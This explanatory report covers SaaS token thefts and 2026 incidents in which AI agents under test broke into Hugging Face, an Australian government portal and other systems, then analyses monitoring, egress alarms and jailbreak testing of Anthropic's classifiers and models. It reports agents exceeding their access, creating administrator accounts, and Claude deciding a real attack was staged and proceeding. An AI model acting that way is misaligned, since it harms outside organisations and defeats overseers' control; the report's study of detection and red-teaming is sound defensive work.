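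In *Securing data in SaaS to SaaS applications*, Tremante, Sobel and Conolly describe a system that Cloudflare began developing after the breach. It splits each token into two parts that are useless alone. The connected service keeps one part and Cloudflare keeps the other, so every request has to pass through Cloudflare. Cloudflare can compare each request with a baseline and cut the service off within seconds by deleting the part it holds. A company using the system would depend on Cloudflare for all its connections, and a fault at Cloudflare could interrupt all of them at once.

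### What automatic suspension costs

The response to the Drift breach suggests what a false alarm would interrupt. As a precaution, Salesforce disconnected Salesloft's main sales platform as well as Drift, although the investigation found only limited reconnaissance on the sales platform. Salespeople could still make calls, send emails and book meetings, but their activity no longer reached Salesforce. Changes to customer records also stopped syncing, some automated tasks did not run, and sales forecasts were out of date or unavailable. Salesloft's staff had to help customers reconcile the two sets of data before switching the connection back on. Drift was offline from 5 to 16 September, which left customers' websites without their chat agent.

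An automatic rule would usually suspend one connection for a few hours, but it might do so often. If a company with 40 connected services suspended any that its detector flagged, a false alarm rate of 0.1% per connection per day would lead to about 15 wrongful suspensions a year. Salesforce points out that legitimate activity rises at the end of each quarter, so many of these suspensions would come when they would disrupt the sales team most. The checking software can also cause interruptions. Salesforce's *ApiAnomalyEvent* includes an outcome in which the system blocks a user because a security rule took more than three seconds to run.

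Whether suspension is worthwhile depends on how likely an alarm is to be real. If p is that probability, C is the cost of a wrongful suspension and L is the loss that suspension would still prevent, the operator should suspend when

p > C / (C + L)

Suppose a theft would cost $500,000. If suspending a chat agent costs $2,000 in lost enquiries, doing so saves money on average when more than 0.4% of alarms are real. For a connection that processes orders and costs $50,000 to interrupt, the threshold is about 9%. A detector with 1% real alarms could therefore suspend the chat agent automatically but should only alert someone about the order system. The loss that suspension can prevent also shrinks as the theft proceeds, and once the export has finished, suspending the token prevents only further thefts.

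An operator can reduce C by suspending less of a service's access. A chat agent normally needs only a few records at a time, so it could still answer visitors if the operator blocked only its bulk exports. The same rule would not suit a backup service, which has to copy everything. A request from an unlisted address justifies suspending the token entirely, because a genuine service should never send one. For this to work, the supplier has to announce new addresses before using them.

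### Klue: a similar theft, noticed within a day

In June 2026, an intruder stole customers' tokens from Klue, which Martin's *OAuth Hacks Return* describes as an AI platform for information about competitors. Klue's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary* (2026) dates the theft to 11 June, when the intruder used a compromised GitHub credential to add code that collected the tokens. The security company Huntress (2026), one of the victims, reports that the initial credential dated from an abandoned prototype and that nobody had disabled it.

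Salesforce alerted Klue on 12 June, and Klue cut off the intruder the same morning. In the Drift case, the tokens were revoked 12 days after the first thefts from Salesforce accounts. The Klue intruder still had time to copy a lot of data. SecuriTricks' *Klue Integration Abused in Salesforce Data Theft* (2026) describes about 24 hours of automated copying, with bursts of nearly 1,000 queries in 15 minutes. Salesforce returns at most 2,000 records per request, so one burst could have copied up to 2 million records.

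Some of the copying went on for more than six hours, which would have given a person time to respond to an alarm. The intruder also made more mistakes than the one at Cloudflare. Datadog Security Labs' *Detecting the Klue supply chain attack in Salesforce instances* (2026) found spikes in failed requests, because the intruder's programs asked for tables that were too large or that Klue had no permission to read. A finished integration would rarely need to make such requests, so a rise in its error rate can be a sign of theft even when the number of rows looks normal.

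Individual victims still found out slowly. On 13 June, Klue sent a general alert without saying whose data the intruder had taken. On 16 June, Huntress's staff began receiving emails demanding contact within 48 hours. The company confirmed the theft by searching its query logs from Salesforce and from Gong, another service it had connected to Klue. Huntress warns that some suppliers provide such logs only on request, which can take hours.

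Klue published four outside addresses that the intruder had used, and address restrictions could have blocked queries from all of them. Such restrictions would not stop a thief who sends queries from the supplier's own servers, and Klue's intruder had already run code there.

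## AI agents that entered outside systems in 2026: who noticed, and when

In the Drift and Klue thefts, an outsider used credentials that belonged to a trusted service. In other incidents in 2026, an AI developer's own agent entered another organisation's systems during testing or training without anyone telling it to. The developer can store the agent's transcript, which contains the model's written reasoning, its commands and their results. No victim of an ordinary break-in could get such a record, but somebody has to read it in time. In the three cases below, developers recognised what their agents had done days or months later.

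### Three warnings before the Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. On 11 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing entered Hugging Face's production systems, the machines that run its public service. The agents were looking for the answers to the test, ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. According to the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August, they ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers, gained full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories.

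OpenAI's staff had already seen signs of trouble three times. In late May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents through a shared internal service, and saw agents using the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and found the messages too, but on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. On 5 July, after the agents overloaded the shared service, responders discovered that the agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, revoked credentials and rebuilt the service. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day.

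These warnings came about 46, 14 and 6 days before the breach. The June alarm detected a network scan, which people promptly investigated and traced to ExploitGym. Scanning a network is fairly ordinary in a test of hacking skill, so this explained the scan but did not show that the run was safe. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant the messages between agents were, although another team had seen some of them in May.

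### How Hugging Face and OpenAI connected their investigations

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, credits detection software that uses a language model to separate real signals from daily noise. The software flagged the compromise by linking several signals. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the agents were inside for about two and a half days, until Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July. That was short compared with the Drift breach, but the agents had needed less than 13 hours to get from one server process to administrator access across several groups of machines.

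noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that several security tools had produced earlier signals, but the alerts did not get high enough priority. Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* adds that Hugging Face's defences blocked many attempts over several days, but nobody followed up. Kaspersky, which sells security products, recommends raising the priority of blocked attempts when their number jumps. This is sensible because an agent can try hundreds of approaches where a person might try five, and each failure can leave a log entry. The breach began on a Saturday, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

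Hugging Face did not know whose agents these were. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's own monitoring flagged unusual calls to identity services at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. While investigating, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved, and on 20 July they asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them in response to the break-in, and had found an OpenAI host name during its investigation. OpenAI recognised its part in the breach nine days after the breach began, and told Hugging Face the same day.

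Even on 19 July, OpenAI's staff responded more slowly than the agents acted. At 14:43, agents began reading 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, in OpenAI's own cloud storage, including some that belonged to the monitoring tool that had raised the alarm. Staff began stopping the test runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alarm.

### Anthropic's search through 141,006 test runs

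OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Willison's *20 posts tagged "accidental-cyberattacks"* (2026) quotes the results Anthropic published on 30 July. Of 141,006 evaluation runs, six had gained access to real organisations' systems, in three incidents. Four of the six affected the same organisation, and the earliest incident dated from April. An outside company hosted the tests, and a misunderstanding between it and Anthropic left Claude with internet access, although the prompts told Claude it had none.

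In one run, Claude uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software. Automated scanners outside Anthropic removed it after about an hour, but it had already run on 15 real systems. Anthropic's review found the run long afterwards.

The transcript showed investigators Claude's reasoning, which no outside log could record. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) reports that Claude had identified the upload as a real attack if the internet was real, and as "not okay". Claude then concluded that its surroundings were staged and went ahead. The software library's log would probably show only a new account and an upload.

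Anthropic could have found these runs earlier if it had been reading more of its transcripts. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that it monitored some high-risk tests as they happened, but generally ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. A sample is a poor way to find something this rare. If reviewers choose a share s of all runs at random, their chance of including at least one of the six is approximately

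1 − (1 − s)^6

A 1% sample has a 6% chance, and a 10% sample has a 47% chance. Anthropic would have had to review about 39% of all runs to reach a 95% chance. Even then, the reviewer would have to recognise what the transcript showed.

Searching every transcript is practical partly because reviewers can take their time. A detector with a 0.1% false alarm rate would wrongly flag about 141 of the 141,006 runs, which a small team could read in a few days. Reviewers responding to a live alarm would have to act faster. When Anthropic began its search, the April incident was at least 11 weeks old, and the package had already sent credentials from a security company's system back to Claude. The search could help victims replace credentials and help Anthropic repair its tests, but it was too late to stop the access.

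The results of a retrospective search also depend on where people look and what they look for. Anthropic's July search covered cybersecurity evaluations. In October, the company disclosed other agent activity. This included 20 incomplete visa applications on a US State Department website, according to a New York Times report that Willison quotes. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, searched its own records for activity by OpenAI's agents and found unauthorised edits and hundreds of thousands of data queries. The edits appear to have begun in May, about five months before Wikimedia reported them.

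Large searches need suitable software and can be expensive. Hugging Face first tried to analyse more than 17,000 logged events with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own machines, and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days. According to noze, a simple scan recovered only a quarter of the stolen secrets, and Hugging Face had to decode the recorded traffic to find the rest. OpenAI says reviewing its agents' past activity costs more than $500,000 a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026).

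### An email to the Australian government

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare Statistics Portal, a data site linked to Australia's public health insurance system. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent accessed both public and non-public files. The government learned of the breach only in September, from what Bot Mutiny describes as an email to a public inbox. The delay was at least 63 days, counting from 30 June to 1 September.

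The government found out from an email, so its own logs had probably not raised an alarm that anyone recognised. Besides the portal, Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*, reported three other potentially compromised government systems on 24 September, and OpenAI later notified Australia about a sixth government site. According to Kobie (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that the company had taken "way too long". The government may also have lost time after the email arrived, since Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that reveal delays in Canberra.

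Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. He said models had accessed government websites during internal training and evaluation in ways nobody had directed, and that the company should have handled its response better. Xinhua's *OpenAI imposes new precautions following breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that Kwon supported mandatory reporting of such incidents. At the same hearing, Anthropic said its transcript review had found no unauthorised interactions with Australian government systems. Stored transcripts can therefore help a developer check whether its models accessed a government's systems without authorisation, if the search covers the right runs.

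The three cases compare as follows:

| | Hugging Face | Anthropic's test runs | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | 11 to 13 July | April onwards | June |
| Developer's records | Reasoning, commands and messages between agents | Six transcripts among 141,006 | Undirected access during training or evaluation |
| Traces at the victim | Blocked attempts, then over 17,000 logged events | In one case, a package that ran on 15 systems | Access to public and non-public files |
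| First to notice | Hugging Face | Scanners caught the package; Anthropic found the runs responsible | Apparently OpenAI |
| Developer's detection delay | 9 days | At least 11 weeks for the earliest | Somewhere between June and the September email |
| Victim told | 20 July | Public report on 30 July | September |

A developer that detects a breach can delay telling the victim for its own reasons. Google learned in July that its Gemini model had broken into three companies during a test in May, but it did not disclose this publicly until the Wall Street Journal asked in September. Willison quotes Google's explanation that the model had caused no harm and had stopped each time it determined that the company was real. Even if a developer has reason not to disclose a breach publicly, the affected companies still need to know. At one of the three, the model had guessed a password that someone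 else could also guess.

### Which agent, which task and whose responsibility

An ordinary access log identifies a user by their credential. At OpenAI, many research jobs shared one credential for the internal service that the agents misused, so the credential alone could not show which agent had made a request. The agents also created their own identities, including 22 administrator accounts that responders eventually removed. The alarm on 19 July pointed to a group of internal roles, and staff had to work out afterwards that ExploitGym had caused it.

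A useful log entry for an agent would include the credential, the run number, the model version, the task and the person responsible for it. If the agent starts another agent or creates an account, the new identity should keep a link to the original run. Responders could then ask the person responsible whether the task called for the activity. METR's staff recognised the theft of their key in a similar way, by comparing usage with the evaluations they had launched. Responders could also stop one run without shutting down everyone's work. OpenAI is building software to find and halt runs by type of job, agent or task, which will work only if the records contain those details.

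The person named in the log as responsible for a run also needs the authority to stop it. On 27 June, the evaluation kept running even though OpenAI had already identified it. OpenAI now plans clearer rules for who can pause a run, who must take part in the response and who can approve a restart.

### Watching what leaves the network

The earlier cases in this field mostly involved requests coming into a service. An agent reaches an outside system through outgoing requests, which the operator may not see if it monitors only incoming ones. A test that should have no internet access should make no outside connections, so any successful connection is enough to trigger an alarm, without calculating an average or standard deviation. At Anthropic's testing partner, such an alarm could have revealed the faulty setup on the first connection.

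At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, OpenAI's agents made their first successful outside connection after the July rebuild. They first obtained data from Hugging Face's production systems more than 76 hours later, at 04:38 on 11 July. An alarm on that first connection would have given staff plenty of time to stop the runs.

This alarm is harder to set up than it sounds because some shared services inside a test network have good reasons to use the internet. The operator has to link each outgoing request to the run that caused it and check the destination against an approved list. The first page OpenAI's agents reached was a bug tracker, which probably wouldn't be on a list of sites for downloading software packages.

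Anthropic now blocks all outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default. OpenAI is limiting connections to approved destinations and adding independent controls that raise an alarm when something tries to get around the limits. Kaspersky advises potential victims to restrict outgoing traffic too, since most servers do not need to contact arbitrary outside machines. These restrictions also make it harder for an intruder who takes over a server to copy data out.

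Some tests require internet access, however. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave agents internet access during cybersecurity tests. Across 122 attempts, it found 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet, including some directed at real people. A log of those tests would contain many permitted connections, so monitoring them requires knowing the limits of the exercise. Anthropic now asks its outside testers to supply those limits to a monitor that tracks the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and to end any run that exceeds them.

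### Why tests had weaker monitoring than public services

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company already monitored its models' written reasoning in many training runs and most internal coding work, but not in the evaluations that led to the breach. For those evaluations, OpenAI had also turned off the classifiers that block customers from using its models for dangerous cybersecurity work, in order to measure the most its models could do.

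Turning off a blocking classifier makes sense in such a test because the test would otherwise partly measure the classifier. A monitor that reads the transcript and intervenes only when the agent leaves the test avoids this problem, so developers can keep watching their most capable models without making them look less capable. IST found that the OpenAI, Anthropic and British incidents shared three conditions: disabled classifiers, a route to the internet and no real-time monitoring.

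ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages, so each was about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the other 700. An operator could remove such tasks or monitor them most closely. Anthropic now tells its outside testers to check that a task is solvable before they run it, because agents often look for other routes when it isn't.

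### Would the new alarms have been early enough?

OpenAI now requires monitoring of its stronger models' written reasoning in all training and evaluation runs that use tools. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity, and the most severe alarms page someone at any hour. If the people paged cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. After the Medicare breach, Kwon announced additional monitoring so that staff can intervene immediately if a model uses the internet in an unintended way during training.

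Under the 30-minute rule, the alarm of 19 July would have led to the runs being paused by about 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the 956 secrets. The rule might also have changed the decision of 27 June, because staff would have had to show that the alarm was false, not just trace it to a known test.

When Anthropic's new classifier detects an agent trying to escape from a test or unexpectedly gaining internet access, it blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. Automatic stopping suits tests better than it suited the business connections in the Drift case, because a false alarm in a test usually means only repeating a run. Using the classifier in training is harder, since a model could learn to evade it. Anthropic says it modified the training version to avoid encouraging this.

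OpenAI says its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI made the monitors better at finding this kind of behaviour after studying the incident, so the breach is no longer a fair test of how they would handle something new. The company also gives no false alarm rate. That rate matters because human reviewers can mistake correct warnings for false alarms, as Anthropic's sometimes did with warnings about flawed training tasks, which left those tasks in use for longer. In October 2026, METR published an outside review of OpenAI's internal monitoring that found gaps in its coverage, which OpenAI has since extended.

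### The companies' explanations and their critics

Anthropic blames its incidents on a failure of operational security and on two faults in the models: they explained away evidence that the systems were real, and they would take harmful actions to finish a narrow task. Anthropic says its own instructions also contributed by wrongly stating that Claude had no internet access. IST wants to see more of the prompts, so that outsiders can separate the model's behaviour from the effects of poor instructions.

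OpenAI describes the Hugging Face breach as a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that drew agents away from their goals. Its technical report says that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, while its blog post from the same day says they "should have".

IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) puts more weight on the missed warnings and says the report leaves open what standards and controls the industry should adopt. A post on the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, argues that OpenAI wrongly treats the problem as mostly prosaic, and objects that the technical report includes almost none of the models' words and none of the staff's reasoning. OpenAI's blog post does quote the models at some length, so the lack of staff reasoning is the more serious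 gap. Other operators would learn a lot from knowing why a correctly investigated alarm on 27 June did not stop the test.

The independent review published in August alongside OpenAI's report was not designed to answer that question. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). All three missed warnings came before then.

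## Attack tests repeated at each release: Anthropic's filters and models

Besides measuring hacking skill with tests like ExploitGym, developers run attack tests on their own safeguards. Anthropic has published results for several versions of one filter, and an Italian institute has run matching tests on three of Anthropic's models. Both sets of results include the raw counts, so outsiders can check how much evidence a better score in a later test provides.

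### How the filters screen traffic

Anthropic calls its filters constitutional classifiers. It trains each one on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a written set of rules about what to block or allow. The versions compared here are meant to stop a model from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The first generation used one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's answer. The answer classifier had no access to the prompt, and Anthropic later found in tests that some harmful answers look harmless without it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes three newer designs that address this weakness.

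The exchange classifier is the earliest of the three. It checks the prompt, then checks the answer together with the prompt while the model is still writing, so it can stop an answer before it is finished. Screening required about 50% more compute as a result, because a larger classifier had to process every answer.

The two-stage version requires less computation. A small classifier checks every exchange and passes about 10% to a more accurate classifier roughly three times its size. A false alarm in the first stage adds some computation but doesn't interrupt the user, so Anthropic could set that stage to flag almost anything suspicious.

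In the production system, published in January 2026, the first stage is a linear probe, which takes very little computation. As the language model processes each token of text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. The probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds the results to get a harm score. For one open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, against about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. If the score exceeds a threshold, a separate classifier examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores to decide whether to block it. Out of a million exchanges, about 55,000 reach the second stage and 500 are blocked. Combining the scores works well because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

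### What a trial on live traffic can show

Before launch, Anthropic tested the production system on real requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, without letting the results affect users. The system flagged 0.05% of requests, compared with 0.38% for the first-generation system that Anthropic's researchers described in 2025.

That comparison makes the new design look better than it is. When Cunningham and colleagues built their own version of the first-generation system, it flagged only 0.073% of production traffic, so most of the improvement did not come from the new designs. The exchange classifier and the two-stage version flagged even less than the production system, at 0.038% and 0.036%. The production system's clearest advantage is that it uses 3.5% of the first generation's compute.

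A flag rate also differs from a false alarm rate, because some flagged requests may be real attempts to get help with weapons. Such attempts are so rare that most flagged requests are probably harmless. The trial couldn't show how many harmful requests the system missed, since nobody checked the 99.95% it didn't flag. Anthropic could only find that out by having people attack the system.

### Thirteen weaknesses against two

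Anthropic offered outside testers maximum bounties of $25,000 to $35,000, depending on the round. Testers received eight weapons-related questions and looked for a single method that would get the model to answer as many as possible. A language model graded the answers against a checklist based on what an unprotected model had written. A method counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it produced answers to at least six questions with at least half the unprotected model's detail.

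The requirement for detail matters because an attack that gets past a filter can also make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on a set of graduate-level science questions. It scored 32.3% and 49% under two attacks that had worked on the first-generation filters.

Testers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the first-generation system and 2 in 226,000 to the exchange classifier. That is 18.7 and 8.8 per million queries, so the rate fell by about half. But chance has a large effect on such small counts. Statisticians usually model counts of rare, independent events with the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of seeing k events when the average is λ:

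P(k) = λ^k × e^(−λ) / k!

A 95% interval covers the averages that are reasonably consistent with the count. At the lower limit, a count at least as high as the real one would have a 2.5% chance. At the upper limit, a count at least as low would have a 2.5% chance. For 13 vulnerabilities the interval runs from 6.9 to 22.2, and for 2 it runs from 0.24 to 7.2. Dividing by the number of queries gives the rates:

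| System | Vulnerabilities | Queries | Per million queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10.0 to 32.0 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1.1 to 32.0 |
| Two-stage | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 2.9 to 20.5 |
| Production | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28.1 |

The intervals for the first two systems overlap almost completely. Systems with overlapping intervals can still differ, so the counts need a direct comparison. The exchange classifier received about a quarter of the 921,000 queries sent to the two systems. If both were equally weak, testers would still find two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities in the exchange classifier about 25% of the time. They would need to send about two million queries to each system to have an 80% chance of confirming that the rate had halved.

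Combining the three newer designs gives a clearer result. Together they had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If they were no better than the first generation, a result this good would occur about 4.5% of the time. This is moderate evidence that the newer designs are better as a group, but it can't show which is best.

The calculation also assumes that every query has the same small chance of success, but testers learn as they go, and a skilled one may find several vulnerabilities. Anthropic changed the test before using it on the two-stage and production systems. It replaced four of the eight questions, gave testers practice questions and raised the top reward, all of which may have made the testers more effective. It also cut the rewards for methods that answered fewer questions, which may have left some vulnerabilities unreported. The systems protected different Claude models too,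 although Cunningham and colleagues argue that this matters less than the quality of the classifiers.

### When a test finds nothing

Nobody found a method that answered all eight questions on the production system at half the unprotected model's detail, despite an estimated 1,736 hours of testing. A result of zero still leaves room for some risk. If each query has a chance p of success, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

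p = 3 / n

This is the rule of three, which gives the highest success rate still reasonably consistent with no successes in n attempts. For 198,000 queries, that rate is about 15 per million.

Testers of the first-generation system found four methods that answered all eight questions in 695,000 queries, or about 5.8 per million. At that rate, testers would find an average of 1.1 such methods in 198,000 queries, and would find none about 32% of the time. Finding none in the production system is therefore weak evidence that it resists these methods better than the first generation did.

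The two-stage version also had a clean result after 569,000 queries. A system as weak as the first generation would have had only about a 4% chance of that. Experts outside the bounty programme did find methods that worked across the questions, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools. The rule of three covers only attackers like those in the test, and more skilled ones may succeed much more often.

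An accurate classifier can also fail because of the software around it. Cunningham and colleagues found that infrastructure bugs could be effective jailbreaks. If a bug keeps an exchange from reaching the classifier, or makes the service disregard its output, the classifier's accuracy makes no difference. The login check on the METR researcher's server failed in a similar way. Tests of the classifier alone would miss such bugs, so operators have to test the whole service. Each day, they could also send the live service a few requests that the filter should always block, and set an alarm for any that get an answer.

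### Fable 5's first weeks

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026, had similar filters for cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic reports that it had tested them for thousands of hours with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private organisations. No tester had found a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards across a wide range of tasks.

Three days after the release, the US government imposed export controls on the model. It had learned that researchers at Amazon had bypassed the filters and got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the model, and because Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, it suspended access for everyone.

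Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass was minor because several weaker models could find the same flaws and Anthropic had deliberately set the filters to block some low-risk work as a safety margin. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. The 99% figure covers only a technique Anthropic already knew. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

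This case also shows why a count of jailbreaks can mislead, because a bypass that produces routine security advice counts the same as one that helps someone attack a power grid. Anthropic has drafted a severity scale from 0 to 4, based on how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. A jailbreak can become less severe without any change to the model if other tools come to offer the same help. An agreed scale could help with disputes such as the one in SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, in which a hacker announced a jailbreak soon after the launch and Anthropic said it wasn't a real one.

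Anthropic also opened a permanent programme for reporting cybersecurity jailbreaks in Fable 5, so outsiders can keep testing between releases, when Anthropic may still be changing the filters.

In August, Anthropic relaxed the biology filter. It rewrote the rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally blocked dangerous content. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), this reduced the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. The announcement gives no attack success rate for the new filter. A relaxed filter needs new attack tests at least as much as a tightened one, because an attack that used to fail may now work.

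### The same requests to three models

Filters for weapons and hacking cover only part of what a model should refuse. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested a much wider range of harmful requests. Franco heads the AI security lab at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence (AI4I), which assembled 7,826 requests in ten categories, including fraud, privacy and child safety. Another language model then attacked Anthropic's models with no human expert involved.

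Three models faced the same two attacks, one adaptive and one that made a single attempt per request. That gave 15,652 attempts on each model:

| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive attack | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Single-attempt attack | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Both attacks together | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Attempts that got any answer | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |

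Fable 5.1, the newest of the three, had the highest attack success rate. Chance can't explain the differences, because with this many attempts the margin of error on each combined rate is less than half a percentage point. Differences in how AI4I ran and judged the tests matter much more.

Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 also faced almost 47,000 fixed attacks each, which succeeded 0.17% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 0.04% against Fable 5. An operator who only replayed a list of attacks would have seen very little of either model's weakness.

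### A panel of five judges

AI4I counted successes in two steps. During the attack, a scoring model flagged answers that looked harmful. Five models from five companies then reviewed the flagged answers, and AI4I counted an attempt as successful only if at least four models judged the answer harmful.

The judges differed widely. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash classified 20.0% of the flagged answers as harmful, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Pro classified 66.5% as harmful. A panel limits any one judge's influence, but the choice of panel still affects the result. The study's first version, *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), used three judges and a majority vote and reported that the strongest adaptive attack succeeded against Opus 4.8 about 11% of the time. With five judges and the stricter rule, the figure was 8.52%.

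AI4I kept every judge's vote, so Franco could recalculate the results under other rules. Attacks succeeded least often against Fable 5 under all of them. When one or two votes were enough, Opus 4.8 did slightly worse than Fable 5.1. When all five judges had to agree, the success rates were 1.37% for Opus 4.8, 0.82% for Fable 5 and 4.11% for Fable 5.1. Lenient judging is unlikely to explain Fable 5.1's disadvantage against Fable 5, because that disadvantage grows as the rule gets stricter.

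The panel could correct the scoring model's false alarms but not its misses, because it never received the answers that the model did not flag. No one has checked a large sample by hand. In a small sample checked by hand, about a fifth of the successful attacks produced answers that began with a refusal or a warning and then supplied the harmful content. A judge that read only the opening lines would have counted these attacks as failures.

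To separate the effect of an attack from a model's ordinary behaviour, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, sent each harmful request to eight open-weight models, first plainly and then as part of an attack. They used the same judges for both. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. AI4I's figures have no baseline for plain requests, so some of the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 may have used requests that it would have answered anyway.

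### The attacker changed too

The biggest problem with the comparison is that AI4I changed the attacking model. It used a version of Qwen3 32B, an open-weight Chinese model, against Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. When it tested Fable 5.1 some months later, it used a version of the newer Qwen3.8 27B, because the older attacker was no longer the strongest available. A better attacker would succeed more often against Fable 5.1 even if Fable 5.1 were no weaker than Fable 5.

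Franco gives three reasons to doubt that a stronger attacker explains the whole difference. The two attackers are similar in size and belong to the same family. A stronger attacker should also have raised the success rates of single-attempt and adaptive attacks by about the same factor, but the single-attempt rate rose far more. Finally, the adaptive success rate for child safety fell from 10.17% to 5.49%, which a stronger attacker wouldn't cause.

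None of these arguments is conclusive. Models of similar size can differ greatly in ability when one is much newer. A more persuasive attacker may help most when it has only one attempt, because an adaptive attack can recover from a bad start. The fall in child safety is the strongest of the three, but AI4I also changed the scoring model for the adaptive attack on Fable 5.1. The judges confirmed 93.8% of what the new scorer flagged, compared with 59.9% for Fable 5. The new scorer may have flagged only the clearest cases and missed others, which would make Fable 5.1 look safer than it is.

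Fable 5's rate was low partly because it often gave no answer. Among the adaptive attempts that got an answer, the success rates were much closer, at 10.13% for Opus 4.8, 9.74% for Fable 5 and 12.07% for Fable 5.1. The single-attempt rates stayed far apart, at 3.07%, 0.69% and 9.50% in the same order. An empty answer is still a successful defence because the attacker gets nothing, but it doesn't show whether the model or a filter stopped the attack.

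Filters may explain part of the difference between the two Fable models. AI4I published its first results on 15 June, so it probably tested Fable 5 with the model's very broad launch filters. Anthropic says that on most of its own products, cybersecurity requests blocked by the filters go to Opus 4.8 instead. In AI4I's tests, attacks in that category succeeded 0.28% of the time against Fable 5 and 9.24% against Opus 4.8, so blocked requests probably came back empty in AI4I's setup. A service that passes them to Opus 4.8 could be easier to attack.

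AI4I could settle the main question by running the new attacker against Fable 5. Anthropic did this with one of its own tests, described in *System Card* (2026), its safety report on Fable 5.1. In the test, an automated attacker gets up to 400 calls to the protected model and tries to complete a harmful hacking task. Anthropic removed two tasks, added seven and replaced a grading model, then reran the test on four models and found Fable 5.1 about as robust as Fable 5.

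This result is compatible with AI4I's, because Anthropic tested only hacking. In AI4I's cybersecurity category, attacks on both Fable models rarely succeeded, at 0.28% and 1.17%. The large increases were in other categories. For example, the success rate of single attempts rose from 0.5% to 15.7% in the category covering fraud and other economic crime. In line with AI4I's results, the system card also shows that the model behind Fable 5.1 gave undesirable answers to plain harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did, although the standard instructions in Anthropic's own chat application reduced the problem.

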